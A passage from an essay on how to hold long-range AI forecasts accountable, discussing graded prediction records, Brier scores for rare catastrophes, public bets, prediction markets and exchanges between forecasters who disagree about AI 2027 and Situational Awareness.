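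Finally, the forecaster publishes the results, including the misses. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It reports a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent if partial hits count as half. But a success rate alone is a poor measure of skill, because anyone can raise it by choosing safer predictions. If each prediction had a probability, a Brier score would show whether the forecaster knew which ones were risky.

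Published scores help readers choose whom to trust. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu analysed two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and noted growing evidence that people with accurate records tend to stay accurate. It is less clear whether this holds for AI, since superforecasters with excellent records on other subjects did badly at predicting AI benchmark results.

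### Why scores arrive too late

Long-range forecasts can't be scored until after people need the scores, and none of these steps can solve that problem. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe ways of identifying skilled forecasters when questions won't resolve for years, such as looking at their behaviour or comparing their answers with other people's. These methods are substitutes for a track record, and if nearly everyone shares the same mistaken view, as they did about mathematics, judging forecasters by their agreement with others will reward the mistake.

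Rare events make the problem worse. Sempere points out that if a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, people who predict no change will usually have the better record. Suppose the catastrophe happens in the 50th year. After 49 quiet years, a forecaster who always said 2 percent has a total Brier score of 0.02, and one who always said zero has a perfect 0. After the catastrophe, the totals are 0.98 and 1.00, so the better forecaster takes 50 years to move ahead and then leads by only 0.02.

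Saying in advance what evidence would change one's mind makes it harder to shift the criteria later. *Situational Awareness*, an essay from 2024, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade, and stated what evidence would reverse each verdict. This safeguard is only partial, because the grader still chose which predictions counted as major.

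### Bets

A public bet forces two people to agree on an event, a deadline and a judge, and whoever is wrong loses the stake. If one person thinks an event is 70 percent likely and the other thinks it is 30 percent likely, each expects to gain $40 on average from an even bet of $100. But accepting the bet shows only that one puts the chance above 50 percent and the other below. To show more than that, they would have to state the odds at which they would stop betting.

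Some indirect evidence suggests that prediction markets, which work much like bets, improve accuracy. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* compared a prediction market with intelligence-style reports written in prose. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. But the market pooled many people's opinions and required numbers, while readers had to infer probabilities from the reports. Either difference could explain the result, even if the stakes made no one try harder.

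People who disagree about AI often fail to agree on a bet because they expect the same things in the near future. In late 2021, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought advanced AI would probably be disastrous, held long discussions with people who disagreed. Sempere notes that no string of $100,000 bets followed. Some views of AI imply a catastrophe with little warning, so people who hold them make few short-term predictions that differ from anyone else's.

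Money is also a poor reward for predicting a disaster that would make it worthless. The sceptic can get round this by paying first. Suppose he gives a worried opponent $100 today, and she agrees to pay back $200 in ten years if civilisation is still there. At 5 percent interest his $100 would grow to $163, so the deal favours her only if she puts the chance of disaster above about 19 percent. It doesn't work for someone who puts the chance at 5 percent and still considers that alarming. The sceptic also has to trust her to pay a decade later.

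### Work between opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and say beforehand which results would count against each of them. Its main advantage over an exchange of essays is that neither side can later call the test unfair. None of the disputes over *AI 2027* went that far, but less formal exchanges with critics can also help. The *AI 2027* authors answered titotal with a list of their most important disagreements and the mistakes they would fix. The Forecasting Research Institute checked titotal's article on the LEAP question for errors before he published it, and changed its report.

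Both exchanges corrected errors without either side having to win the whole argument first. They did much less to settle the larger disagreement, since *AI 2027* still presented a superhuman coder by 2027 as a serious possibility. After months of debate in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters also remained far apart on AI's progress in mathematics.

People who disagree about a long-range question may find it most useful to agree on a short-term question to which they expect different answers. Naam and the AI Futures Project could, for example, have an outside group choose and grade a sample of real research tasks inside a company, and each predict AI's success rate on them six months ahead. The result would show whether benchmark trends carry over to ordinary research work, one of the main points on which they differ, though it would not settle when AGI will arrive.
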